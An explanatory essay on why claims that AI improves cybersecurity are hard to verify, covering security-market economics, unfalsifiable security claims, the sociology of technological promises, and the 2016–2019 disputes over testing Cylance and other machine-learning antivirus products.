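# Evidence and vendor promise in claims that AI improves security

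## Why promises about security products are hard to check

Cybersecurity means protecting computer systems and data from people who want to steal, alter or block them. Organisations do some of this work themselves and buy the rest from vendors, companies that sell security products and services such as antivirus programs, firewalls (filters on the traffic between networks) and monitoring. Many vendors now say that artificial intelligence helps their products detect more attacks, respond faster and reduce customers' losses when an attacker gets through. A lot of money depends on promises like these. Spending on cybersecurity had reached £121 billion by 2020, 58 per cent more than five years earlier, according to Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), an interview study of people who buy, sell and test these products.

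Buyers of security products hope for fewer or less harmful breaches. A breach is an incident in which an attacker gains unauthorised access to an organisation's systems or data. An organisation's security outcome is how often attackers breach it and how much harm follows. Outcomes are hard to count, so claims about products usually rest on a proxy measure, something easier to count that people assume tracks the outcome. Examples include the number of alerts a security team handles in a day and the number of software flaws it finds. An AI tool that halves the time an analyst spends on each alert has improved a proxy measure. Whether fewer breaches follow depends on what the analyst does with the time saved and whether attackers come in by a route that sets off any alert.

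### A year without a breach

If a hospital installs a new detection system in January and reaches December without a breach, the system may have kept attackers out, the hospital may have been lucky, or perhaps no capable attacker tried. Telling these apart would require knowing what would have happened to the same hospital in the same year without the system, which nobody can observe. A bad year is just as ambiguous, since a hospital that suffers one breach with the product might have suffered three without it.

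A year without a breach is weak evidence that a security product works. Suppose, for illustration, that one hospital in ten suffers a breach in a given year and that a good product halves the risk. Then 95 per cent of hospitals with the good product would avoid a breach that year, but so would 90 per cent of hospitals with a product that does nothing. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an evaluator would need to follow about 430 hospitals with the good product and 430 without it for a full year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

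The two groups must also be alike in other respects. The blog Financial Cryptography (2010) reported a finding by the research firm Forrester that firms with more valuable information have more incidents. These firms presumably also buy more security products, so simply comparing heavy and light buyers could make good products look harmful. This is called confounding, where a third factor explains both the use of a product and the outcome. Confounding can also make a product look better than it is, when rich and careful firms buy it and would have done well anyway. A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides who gets the product. Asking customers how well protected they feel can't replace a trial, because firms in the same Forrester research rated their own controls about equally effective however many incidents they had suffered.

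National and worldwide totals have the same weakness. Debate Security set a 58 per cent rise in spending beside a 67 per cent rise in breaches over the same five years and concluded that cybersecurity is failing. The two figures come from separate surveys, one by the insurance broker Marsh with Microsoft and the other by the consultancy Accenture. Attackers also became more sophisticated during the 2010s, as the study notes, so the figures cannot show how much breaches would have risen without the extra spending.

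The financial cryptographer Ian Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, wrote down the sum that a rational buyer would like to do. Let *C* be the average cost of a successful attack and *p* its probability, so that the expected loss is *C* × *p*. A product cuts the cost by some fraction *S* and the probability by some fraction *s*. The loss that remains is *C*(1 − *S*) × *p*(1 − *s*), and the benefit is the difference:

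*b* = *Cp* (*S* + *s* − *sS*)

If a breach costs £1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of happening this year, the expected loss is £100,000. A product that halves the probability (*s* = 0.5) and cuts the cost by a fifth (*S* = 0.2) saves 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6 of that, so it is worth buying at any price below £60,000 a year. Grigg remarks that companies routinely do harder calculations than this one. They can't do it here because nobody can give them *S* and *s*. A vendor can usually supply a detection rate, the share of real attacks or malicious files that the product flags, but this is not the same as *s*. A product might flag 99 per cent of malicious files and barely change the probability of a breach if the attackers who matter log in with stolen passwords instead of using malicious files.

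Grigg argues that a buyer cannot simply test for *s*, and gives the example of a burglar alarm. The owner can check that it beeps, but checking that it reduces burglaries is harder. A hired burglar may be incompetent or unlike the burglars who would really come, and may not report honestly. Real burglars also look for whatever gap the test missed. Attackers, unlike fires, adjust to standard tests and move outside them, so Grigg doubts that the American model of safety certification, Underwriters Laboratories, would work for security. He also quotes the computer scientist Gene Spafford, who imagined a box with a light that should go on whenever the box enters a room with a unicorn in it, and wondered how the inventor could show that it works. Grigg writes in his working notes, *Models in Security* (2006), that the more successful the investment, "the less visible and less measurable your results".

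### Lemons and silver bullets

Sellers of security products may know things about them that buyers cannot find out. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to describe what happens in such a market. Suppose half the cars on offer are worth £8,000 and half £4,000, and only the owners know which is which. Buyers will offer about £6,000, so the owners of good cars keep them. Buyers then learn that the cars on sale are worse than they thought and lower their offers, more of the better cars are withdrawn, and in the end most of the cars sold are bad ones, known in American slang as "lemons".

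*A Security Market for Lemons*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2007), applied this to computer security. His example was Secustick, a USB memory stick whose maker said that it erased itself after too many wrong passwords, that French intelligence had approved it, and that militaries and banks used it. The Dutch website Tweakers.net took the stick apart and found no self-destruct feature, a password check that anyone could bypass, and unencrypted data. Even as an expert, Schneier could not tell whether the rival Kingston stick on his desk was any better, because both companies advertised the same encryption and made the same claims. Real security takes longer to build and test and usually means fewer features, so the weaker stick reaches the shops first and costs less. Schneier saw the same thing in firewalls, where more than a hundred products competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s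 and the winners were the ones that were easy to set up and did not annoy people.

Markets of this kind can recover if buyers get a signal of quality that is hard to fake, such as a warranty or an inspection by an independent mechanic. Schneier examined the signals available for security products and found most of them poor. Buyers rely on reputation and magazine reviews, and reviewers use proxies that are easy to measure, such as how many packets a firewall passes per second or how many known attack patterns a detection product has on file. Serious testing of a complicated product is slow and expensive, and by the time the tester finishes, the vendor has released a new version.

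Grigg disagreed with the diagnosis. He had already set out his alternative on his blog, posting as iang (2006), and on the day Schneier's essay appeared he repeated in Financial Cryptography's *We pluck the lemons; you get the plums* (2007) that security is not about lemons at all. A buyer's ignorance does not imply a knowledgeable seller. Grigg sorts markets by who knows the quality of the thing on sale:

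| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller does not know** | "Limes" (insurance, where customers know their own risks better than the insurer does) | Silver bullets (security) |

In software engineers' slang, a silver bullet is a product that people present as effective with no rational means of backing the claim. The vendor knows no more than the customer about what future attackers plan, and Grigg points to licence terms in which vendors decline to promise that a product suits any particular purpose. He quotes the security researcher Ravi Sandhu: "We are completely clueless about what is good enough." Grigg concedes that his evidence is anecdotal and that he knew of no study that had tested either of his hypotheses.

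The two accounts seem to fit different parts of a vendor's claim. Secustick's maker could surely have known whether the stick encrypted anything, so on that point buyers faced a market for lemons. But the vendor of a well-built detection product may not know whether its customers suffer fewer breaches, unless it has compared them with similar organisations that bought something else or nothing. Silence about outcomes is therefore weak evidence of concealment, because the vendor may have no findings to conceal.

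Grigg also predicts how firms will buy security products. He borrows from the economist Michael Spence, who studied employers hiring strangers on the strength of their diplomas and showed that a belief about what a diploma means can persist as long as nothing contradicts it. In security, Grigg argues, the bad publicity after a breach often costs a firm more than the theft. Competitors hurry to explain why it could not happen to them, and the easiest explanation is that the victim lacked some product they have. The safest course for each firm is then to own what the others own. The shared list of products that results becomes known as best practice. Nobody gains by dropping an item from it, even one that critics think useless, and a firm that tries something better takes the risk alone.

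Secrecy helps the list survive, because firms that hide their breaches also hide which products failed. Grigg credits a 2002 California law with bringing some breaches into public view by requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked. The most famous disclosure came in 2005 from ChoicePoint, a company that traded in personal data, and a wave of similar admissions followed within the month.

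### What buyers said in 2020

For the study by Debate Security, a group that brings industry experts together to discuss the security market, independent consultant Joseph Hubback interviewed more than 100 people between April and September 2020. About half were chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who answer for an organisation's security. The rest included vendors, company chairmen and chief executives, testing bodies, regulators and government agencies. Hubback spoke to each person alone, for at least half an hour and usually about an hour, and promised not to attribute what they said. He asked open questions before raising the lemons idea.

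Ninety per cent of the people Hubback interviewed said that security technology does not work as well as it needs to. When he asked how organisations judge efficacy, nobody referred to a common definition, and almost all needed a couple of minutes to think. "We buy it, and then we cross our fingers," one CISO told him. Only about 20 per cent of the CISOs mentioned, without prompting, that they hire experts to attack a product before relying on it, and only a couple spent more than $10,000 on such a test. The CISO of a telecommunications company, however, said that each detailed set of tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

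A chief technology officer in the sample guessed that 80 per cent of organisations never really investigate whether a tool does its job, 19 per cent look into it somewhat, and 1 per cent test it fully. This is one person's estimate, though others to whom Hubback showed it broadly agreed. More than half of the CISOs said, unprompted, that advice from peers is a key part of how they choose. If few of those peers have tested anything, a product can gain a good reputation that is not based on any test, much as Grigg's account of herding predicts.

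Security vendors spend heavily on persuading buyers who are still uncertain. Hubback cites a calculation by Peter Cohen, based on the 2016–17 accounts of six large security companies, which together spent $4.1 billion of their $9.8 billion revenue, about 41 per cent, on sales and marketing. Cisco spent 19 per cent and Microsoft 17 per cent.

About two-thirds of the interviewees favoured independent and transparent assessment of products, but they agreed less readily on who should pay. An assessor paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient to win more business. If each buyer pays instead, the same test is paid for many times. Most eventually favoured having vendors pay and pass the cost on through their prices, with regulators overseeing the assessors.

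These results deserve some caution. Hubback picked people for their expertise, so his percentages cannot be generalised to the industry. Everyone who saw a problem also agreed with his economic explanation once he offered it, which may partly reflect how people respond to a plausible theory from an interviewer. Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for his time. The study lists it among the vendors that already serve the most demanding government customers, so it would gain if private buyers began to insist on government-style testing. However, Hubback kept editorial control, and a quarter of the vendors he spoke to raised the need for regulation unprompted, which one would not expect of vendors. Most importantly, the 90 per cent figure is a count of opinions. It shows that experienced buyers distrust what they buy, but the interviews could not establish how many breaches better products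 would have prevented.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Security claims are also hard to check for a logical reason, which Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley describes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still succeed later.

A vendor who says "with our product you are safe" claims that the product is sufficient for security, and one breached customer refutes this. A consultant who says "without this measure you are not safe" claims that the measure is necessary. To refute that, a critic would have to find an organisation that is secure without the measure, but no observation can establish that an organisation is secure. Even if it has gone ten years without trouble, the consultant can reply that its luck will run out. The consultant's claim may still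 be true, but it is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible evidence would count against it.

Herley describes the list of security measures as a ratchet. A newly observed or imagined attack can add a measure to it, but nothing can take one off, so mistakes accumulate, and nobody has a systematic way of ranking the measures. His talk *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) illustrates this with passwords. Standard advice holds that every password should be random, strong and used for only one account. For 100 accounts with passwords of 40 random bits each (a bit is one coin toss), a person would have to remember 4,000 bits, plus about 524 more (the logarithm of 100 factorial) to match passwords to accounts. Remembering all 4,524 bits is equivalent to memorising 1,361 digits of pi. Experts went on calling this necessary even though no one can do it from memory.

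The argument applies only to flat statements about being secure or insecure. A claim about rates, such as "organisations with this product suffer 30 per cent fewer breaches in a year than similar organisations without it", can be refuted, given enough organisations and a fair comparison. Whether a vendor's promise can be tested therefore depends largely on its wording. "You cannot defend against AI-driven attacks without AI" is a claim of necessity, and no event could refute it.

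### How a promise about technology works

Akerlof and Grigg both start from a product already on sale. Sociologists of technology start earlier, when there may be little more than a promise, and study what the promise leads people to do. They call this the sociology of expectations. Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues (2020), in *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, trace much of it to the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente's 1993 doctoral thesis.

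Van Lente described a promise-requirement cycle. It starts with a general promise, such as that machine learning will stop malicious software nobody has seen before. The promise attracts attention and money, and customers, funders and regulators then translate it into requirements. For example, the product must catch a stated share of new malicious files, raise few false positives (harmless files flagged as malicious), and run on an old laptop without slowing it down. They later compare progress with the requirements, and in response the promoters may strengthen, qualify or drop the promise. The cycle then starts again from the new version.

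A disappointing result does not always end the cycle. Supporters often tolerate a gap between promise and performance for a time, and promoters offer new evidence or a new account of where the technology is heading. The step of translating promises into requirements matters especially in security, because the people who write requirements need something they can check, and they can mostly check only proxy measures. A product can go through the cycle several times, meeting stricter requirements each time, without anyone learning whether it prevents breaches.

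*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) recommends that people studying such promises ask who is making them, to whom, and what they gain by them now, instead of forecasting whether the promises will come true. A good method is to ask people to recall past promises. Brown and Michael did this for the transplanting of animal organs into humans, interviewing surgeons, researchers, regulators and patients' representatives. In the early 1990s a leading British company in the field had expected to run clinical trials in 1996. A decade later nearly everyone remembered that optimism as naive.

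People who remembered the collapse of hopes for pig organs drew different lessons from it. A kidney surgeon saw no reason to expect obstacles on that scale for stem cells, the newer promise, because they seemed to him to work with nature, whereas pig kidneys had gone against it. A biotechnology researcher closer to the laboratory thought that stem cells would run into "the same brick walls". Remembering an old disappointment does not reliably make people doubt the next promise, since they can always find some way the new technology differs. Brown and Michael also warn about the familiar story in which early hype gives way to disappointment and then to realism. Observers tend to judge how young a technology is by how high the hopes for it are, and then explain the high hopes by its youth, which is circular.

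How uncertain people are about a technology also depends on how far they are from making it. In a 1990 book on the guidance of nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough. The people who build and test a technology are quite uncertain about it because they have seen how it fails. People who are committed to a rival technology, or who object on moral or political grounds, are uncertain too. Doubt is lowest among those in between, who use the technology or manage programmes that depend on it but have never had to make it work.

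The 2020 interviews only partly fit the trough one would expect in the security market, with the engineers who train a detection model at one end, rival vendors at the other, and sales staff and the executives who sign the contract in between. Most of the CISOs were full of doubt, although they are users. The company leaders above them were confident, and assumed that products of the same type work about equally well. Brown and Michael found that the trough is less fixed than MacKenzie's drawing suggests. Scientists who are cautious in the laboratory speak with great confidence when they are raising money, and the trough narrows over the years as more people hear about the failures. Brown and Michael also note that entrepreneurs can profit from a rising share price long before anyone can check the promise, while most of the cost of a later failure falls on investors, patients and public bodies.

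A promise that is hard to check is not necessarily a deception. Dandurand and colleagues stress that expectations are useful because they give innovators a direction, help scattered groups coordinate, and give people a legitimate reason to spend money on something that does not exist yet. Strongly negative expectations can end a line of research before anyone has explored it. They studied a small unit in an international humanitarian organisation that set out to build an AI-assisted mapping system. A vague shared hope that AI would help save lives brought programmers and aid workers together, but each group then expected something different from the system, and the plan proved hard to carry out. In their view, the trouble with talk about AI is that it blurs what a system does today with what it might do later. Tesla, for instance, said in 2016 that its Model S would drive without human input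 by the end of 2017. Such a statement can be sincere and wrong. Saying that a memory stick encrypts data when it does not is different, because the claim concerns the present and the seller can check it.

### Buying before the evidence arrives

The innovation researchers Sjoerd Bakker and Björn Budde distinguish enactors, who develop a technology or promote its future, from selectors, such as investors, customers and industry analysts, who decide which competing promises to back. Whether a promise spreads depends heavily on how closely selectors examine it. In security the main selectors are the buyers, who face the problems with counterfactuals, signals and testing budgets already described.

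Promoters can make the selectors' job harder without meaning to. Pierre-Benoît Joly, who studies the economics of scientific promises, observed that innovators present a technology as brand new because otherwise nobody would fund it. But a claim of radical novelty tends to imply that existing tests no longer apply. Sometimes that is correct. A test built around known malicious files is of little use for judging a product designed to catch unknown ones, and the antivirus vendor Cylance fought with testing laboratories over this sort of question. A buyer can still ask whether the vendor proposes a replacement test, and whether the product could fail it.

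Buyers often have to commit before any evidence exists, because evidence about a product in use comes from organisations that have already bought it. Waiting is also risky. Management scholars distinguish errors of commission, such as buying a product that doesn't work, from errors of omission, such as missing something that changes the industry. British bankers made an error of omission in the 1980s when they saw the cash machine as only a slightly more efficient teller. Theodore Levitt, writing in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1965, described companies with a "used apple policy" of letting others try a new product first, then following quickly if it succeeded. This works only if the followers can see how the first adopters fared. Security buyers often cannot, because firms hide their breaches and seldom publish comparisons, so late adopters may know little more than early ones did. Better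 outcome measures would help, and researchers have proposed several.

Some firms fill this gap by selling judgements about hype. The best known is Gartner, whose analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first "hype cycle" in 1995. The chart shows expectations rising over time to a Peak of Inflated Expectations, falling into a Trough of Disillusionment, and rising again to a Plateau of Productivity. Gartner's analysts place technologies along the curve to help clients decide when to buy. Fenn calls it a mirror held up to reality, while Dandurand and colleagues call it "fraught with incongruences, inconsistencies, and ambiguities". Gartner depends on clients renewing their subscriptions, so its analysts have reason to shape the chart around what clients find useful in making a decision, which may not be what is accurate. Because the vertical axis shows expectations, a product category can be placed anywhere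 on the curve without any data on breaches. Analysts' opinions still influence purchases. One CISO told Debate Security that if a vendor has a good reputation, or an analyst or a peer recommends it, "then we assume the quality is OK".

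## Cylance and the fight over testing antivirus products

Antivirus software should be easier to judge than most security products, because a tester can run a malicious file on a computer with the product installed and see whether the product stops it. Yet from 2016 to 2019, vendors and testing laboratories fought over who could run such tests, which files they should use and whether testers could publish the results. Much of the early fight concerned Cylance, a company in Irvine, California, whose antivirus program CylancePROTECT relied on machine learning.

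### Signatures and statistics

Traditional antivirus programs recognise malware (malicious software) by its signature. When a vendor obtains a new malicious file, it records something that identifies the file, such as a distinctive run of bytes or a hash, a short code computed from the whole file. It sends this signature to its customers' computers, which then block any file that matches. Signatures seldom flag harmless files, but they only work on malware the vendor already knows, and they are easy to evade. Changing one byte of a file changes its hash, and attackers use packers, programs that compress or scramble other programs, to make a different-looking copy for each victim. By the mid-2010s many antivirus products also had other defences, such as blocking web addresses known to spread malware and watching how a program behaves once it starts.

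Cylance's product did not use signatures. According to the company's *The Truth on Broken Samples* (2017), it analyses each file and calculates the probability that the file is malicious. The model was a neural network, which learns from labelled examples which combinations of features tend to occur in malicious files. Such a model can block a previously unseen file if it resembles malware in the training data, but it will also classify some harmless files as malicious.

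Cylance made large promises for this approach. It said in *AI vs AV* (2016) that it was replacing traditional antivirus around the globe. In its *Threat Report Discussion Guide* (2019), it reported a private test by the laboratory SE Labs, in which the product stopped new variations of real malware with an average of 25 months of "predictive advantage", the time between when a model is built and when a threat it recognises appears. The most flattering comparison came in February 2017 from another laboratory, AV-TEST. Barker's *Cylance outshines competition in AV testing stakes* (2017) gave Cylance's score as more than 97 per cent, against an average of 42 per cent for Kaspersky, McAfee, Sophos, Symantec and Trend Micro.

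Cylance also held that the usual tests did not suit its product, much as promoters of radical novelty tend to do in Joly's account. In *From Finland to Israel to Silicon Valley* (2016), it complained that flawed testing methods misled consumers and said that only the end user could judge its technology.

### Laboratories that disagreed

AV-TEST certified CylancePROTECT in January 2016, after what Cylance (2016) called the product's first publicly available test. Cylance said at the time that earlier private tests by third parties had produced "vastly differing results".

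In late January and early February 2016, two laboratories, AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas, compared CylancePROTECT with Kaspersky's business product at their own expense. AV-Comparatives' *Product Comparative Real-World Protection Test* (2016) reports results for 110 pieces of malware then circulating on the internet and 40 exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw in a program such as a web browser to run the attacker's code. Cylance blocked 92 per cent of the malware and Kaspersky 98 per cent, a gap of about seven files. The gap was wider for exploits, with Kaspersky protecting the computer in 39 of 40 cases and Cylance in 29.

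The laboratories' headline exploit scores were 94 per cent for Kaspersky and 63 per cent for Cylance, lower than those counts imply. A product earned five points for stopping an exploit before any of the attacker's code ran, but only four if some code ran and the final malware failed to start. Cylance often stopped attacks only after some code had run, so it lost points on them. The testers had also switched off Windows' own protections and installed software with known flaws. This setup was reasonable for comparing two products, but it means neither score estimates how often a real office computer would become infected.

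A year later, in AV-TEST's comparison, Kaspersky was among the five products that Cylance beat by a wide margin. The two results need not contradict each other. AV-Comparatives let each product use all its defences, so a product that blocked a malicious web address got full credit even if it would have missed the file. AV-TEST used new and unknown malicious programs and ran some of its tests offline, which cut products off from their vendors' online databases. AV-Comparatives' method favours a product with many layers of protection, while AV-TEST's favours one that can judge an unfamiliar file by itself. A buyer would have to know which test is closer to the attacks it faces.

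AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas had trouble getting a copy of CylancePROTECT. Two resellers, one in Italy and one in Austria, could not obtain a licence for them, so they used a third party's. In a wider report on newer products, AV-Comparatives (2016) wrote that a few "next-gen" vendors did not sell to testing laboratories and might revoke a licence key.

Cylance saw the laboratories as the problem. In *Security Testing Houses*, its head of product testing, Skipper (2016), accused some unnamed laboratories of "fraud, bias, software piracy and extortion". Skipper wrote that one had asked Cylance to pay for the right to choose the malware, challenge the results and edit the article, and had threatened to test the product on weak settings if Cylance refused. Skipper offered no documents for this, so an outsider cannot check it. More plausibly, Skipper argued that published tests in which many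 vendors scored 100 per cent were too easy to be of much use to buyers, because everyone in the industry knew such scores were impossible in practice. Skipper advised buyers to test products for themselves.

### Who picks the malware

Cylance argued that a fair test of antivirus products needs unknown malware. It said that laboratories and customers usually get samples from collections of files that antivirus programs have already flagged, so signature-based products score close to 100 per cent, while attackers keep getting past the same products in real offices by repacking their malware. To make unknown samples, Cylance downloaded files that at least ten antivirus engines had flagged, ran them through packers to change their hashes, and gave the results to partners and prospective customers.

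In April 2017 news came out that an engineer at a prospective Cylance customer had compared several products some months earlier, using 48 files that Cylance had supplied. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* reports that Cylance detected all 48 and its competitors somewhat fewer. The engineer grew suspicious of nine files, and further checks found that two were malware and seven were harmless.

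Cylance said that automatic packing had sometimes corrupted the malware so that it no longer ran. It said that this was an accident, that it had fixed the process months earlier, and that it now checked each altered file before sharing it. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison was skewed whether or not anyone intended it. A rival that correctly ignored the seven harmless files could score at most 41 out of 48, or 85 per cent, while Cylance got full marks for flagging them. SecurityWeek put Cylance's false positive rate at just over 14.5 per cent, which is seven divided by 48. Testers normally define that rate as the share of harmless files that a product flags, which here was seven out of seven. However, seven files supplied by Cylance itself are very weak evidence of how the product treats ordinary software.

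Competitors harshly criticized Cylance. Luis Corrons of PandaLabs said that it kept independent testers away unless they accepted its methods, then gave customers a preselected set of files. The year before, Sophos, another vendor, had complained that Cylance switched off default protections in competing products during public demonstrations, according to iTnews' *Sophos and Cylance in public fight over cheating*. Sophos ran its own comparison and posted the video on YouTube. According to Sophos' *Thoughts on comparative testing* (2016), Cylance then threatened the reseller who had supplied its software, and Sophos took the video down at the reseller's request. These accounts come from rivals, and not everyone in the testing business agreed with them. Vikram Phatak, who ran the laboratory NSS Labs, told SecurityWeek that Cylance's execution had been faulty but its approach had not.

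The security researcher David Harley, who worked for the antivirus vendor ESET and so was not neutral either, answered the argument about samples in *The (testing) world turned upside down* (2017). He agreed that shared lists of known malware are a poor basis for ranking products, because every vendor already has them. They can still serve for certification, where failing to detect a known file points to a problem. But Harley wrote that the large independent laboratories make an effort to capture their own malware for comparative tests, so Cylance was attacking a method they had mostly given up. An anonymous tester made the same point to SecurityWeek, and thought that Cylance's disadvantage on common threats was "one of its own making".

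Whoever supplies the files for an antivirus test can largely decide which product wins. Files that antivirus products have already flagged favour products that rely on signatures, and known files put through a packer favour a product that ignores hashes. Buyers who run their own tests face the same problem if the vendor provides the files. A Sophos manager pointed out that an individual buyer can hardly collect a large and representative set. Mike Viscuso of the vendor Carbon Black added that buyers want to stop attacks, and that attackers often work through documents and the operating system's built-in tools.

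Cylance eventually made some concessions to its critics. In 2016 VirusTotal, a website that scans submitted files with many antivirus engines, announced that new engines must show certification or independent reviews by testers who followed the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. In July 2017 VirusTotal (2017) announced that Cylance had joined, with a review by NSS Labs, and had committed to following AMTSO's recommendations.

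### The right to publish

Vendors had tried to control tests through licences long before Cylance. In the late 1990s Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus, stated on its disks and download page that customers could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, including the company's Gauntlet, apparently after asking for permission and not getting it. Gauntlet did badly, and Network Associates protested, citing the clause. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated and then sued, as his office announced in *Spitzer Sues Software Developer to Protect Consumers' Free Speech Rights* (2002).

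Judge Marilyn Shafer largely sided with the state in *People v. Network Associates, Inc.* in January 2003. She found the notice deceptive because it could lead customers to think that some outside law prohibited reviews. It called its restrictions "rules and regulations", while the licence agreement in the box contained no such restrictions and described itself as the entire agreement. Shafer barred the company from using the wording and ordered it to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before adding any new restriction on publishing tests. She did not rule that a plainly worded ban would be illegal. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* noted that similar clauses were common in database software licences and had held back database research.

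CrowdStrike, another "next-generation" vendor, hired NSS Labs in April 2016 to test its product Falcon privately, and considered the tests inaccurate. NSS then decided to test Falcon publicly and got access through another customer, although CrowdStrike's terms prohibited competitive analysis. On 10 February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to stop NSS from presenting the results on 14 February at the RSA Conference, a large industry meeting.

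On 13 February, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block publication of the report. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc* (2017), the judge found that CrowdStrike was unlikely to win its case and that the report disclosed no trade secrets, since NSS had only observed how Falcon responded to attacks. The judge reasoned that CrowdStrike could publicly rebut the results if they were wrong. The judge also cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard contracts that prevent customers from assessing a product, and wrote that the public had "a very real interest" in information about products on the market. NSS published the report the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017).

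CrowdStrike's Falcon came 12th of 13 products in the NSS Labs test and got a "caution" rating, according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. Cylance came third and issued a press release about it. The full comparison cost $2,500. In Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails in Bid to Stop NSS Labs from Publishing Test Results*, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, spoke of "bad tests, bad data and bad results" and pointed out that NSS made money from selling its reports. The two companies later settled, and TechTarget reported that NSS admitted its results for Falcon were incomplete, retracted them and apologised. The judge had been right that the parties could argue in public about the quality of the test, but they didn't resolve the argument until well after many buyers would have made their decisions.

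### Telling vendors in advance

In May 2018 AMTSO adopted a testing standard whose main requirement is that testers disclose their test plans to vendors beforehand. It prescribes no particular test method. AMTSO's members include testers, but most are vendors.

According to the standard's foreword, tests are more likely to be fair if testers and vendors discuss the product and the method first, and opaque or unfair tests make vendors spend money on passing them that they could have spent on research. The disputes of 2016 and 2017 give this some support, because several were about settings that one side said the other had disabled, which vendors could have pointed out before the test.

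NSS Labs objected that a vendor that knows the test plan can tailor its product to the test, which defeats the purpose of independent testing. The vendor's score would then be a poor guide to how the product handles other malware. On 18 September 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO under antitrust law. It alleged that at a February 2017 meeting in San Francisco, vendors had agreed to boycott any laboratory that ignored the coming standard. Symantec had in fact told AMTSO's members by email that it would not deal with such laboratories.

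Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint on 13 August 2019 and allowed NSS to amend it. *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation* (2019) gives several reasons. The standard was voluntary, its foreword offered a plausible justification, and ESET had voted against it. NSS had not properly defined the market or shown that the vendors had power in it. AMTSO also invoked a statute that shields standards bodies from the strictest antitrust rule, and the Justice Department urged the court not to dismiss the claims on that ground. The judge agreed that the statute's application might depend on disputed facts, but did not need to decide the question.

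She was ruling on NSS's complaint before either side had presented evidence, so nobody established whether vendors had used advance notice to prepare for tests. A vendor would presumably gain much less from a plan that gave only the date and product version than from one that revealed where the malware would come from.

NSS filed an amended complaint in October and dropped the case on 3 December 2019, the day before its response to the vendors was due, according to Symantec's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini. NSS Labs (2019) announced the withdrawal but maintained that it had found evidence of a conspiracy when it sued. Law360's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al* records that the court denied AMTSO's request for legal fees in April 2020. NSS Labs closed later that year.

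### Why scores shrink in use

A laboratory score for a machine-learning detector can mislead even when nobody has a stake in the result. The best-known demonstration is *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), which re-examined academic classifiers for Android malware, including DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. Published scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 had made Android malware detection look nearly solved.

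These are F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and recall, another name for the detection rate. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a classifier needs high precision and high recall to score well.

Researchers commonly test such classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the apps, split them into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Shuffling mixes the dates, so the classifier may be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on malware from 2014. Malware comes in families of close relatives, and a classifier trained on one member easily recognises the others. In real use, it has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained. A high share of malware in the test set also raises precision without making the classifier any better,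 because there are fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake. The original MaMaDroid result of 0.99 came from a set that was 86 per cent malware, whereas estimates for real Android apps ranged from 6 to 18.8 per cent.

Pendlebury and colleagues measured both effects on the same collection:

| F1 score | Dates shuffled, 90% malware | Dates shuffled, 10% malware | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16, 10% malware |
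|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Most of the loss for both classifiers came from putting the data in date order. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three classifiers in the study but was the weakest under realistic conditions. DREBIN was ahead for the first few months, and a deep-learning classifier did best over the two test years, averaging 0.64.

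Pendlebury and colleagues trained each classifier once and did not update it for two years, which no commercial vendor would do, so their figures exaggerate the decay a customer would see. They also took their labels from VirusTotal, counting an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and leaving out the roughly 13 per cent of apps in their source collection with one to three flags. Those apps are probably the hardest to classify, and leaving them out inflates every classifier's results. Retraining seems to be only a partial remedy, since an extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

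Cylance's 25 months of predictive advantage would imply much slower decay in a Windows product than in the Android results. The two are hard to compare, because SE Labs tested variations it had made from existing malware, and Cylance reports the figure without any information about false positives.

### Attackers who study the model

The Android classifiers lost accuracy even though no attacker was targeting them specifically. In July 2019 an Australian security firm, Skylight Cyber, tried to beat Cylance's model. Its researchers analysed the model and found that it was biased in favour of a popular video game. SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on an approved list, perhaps to avoid false positives. With simple changes based on this bias, the researchers could make known malware look harmless to the product.

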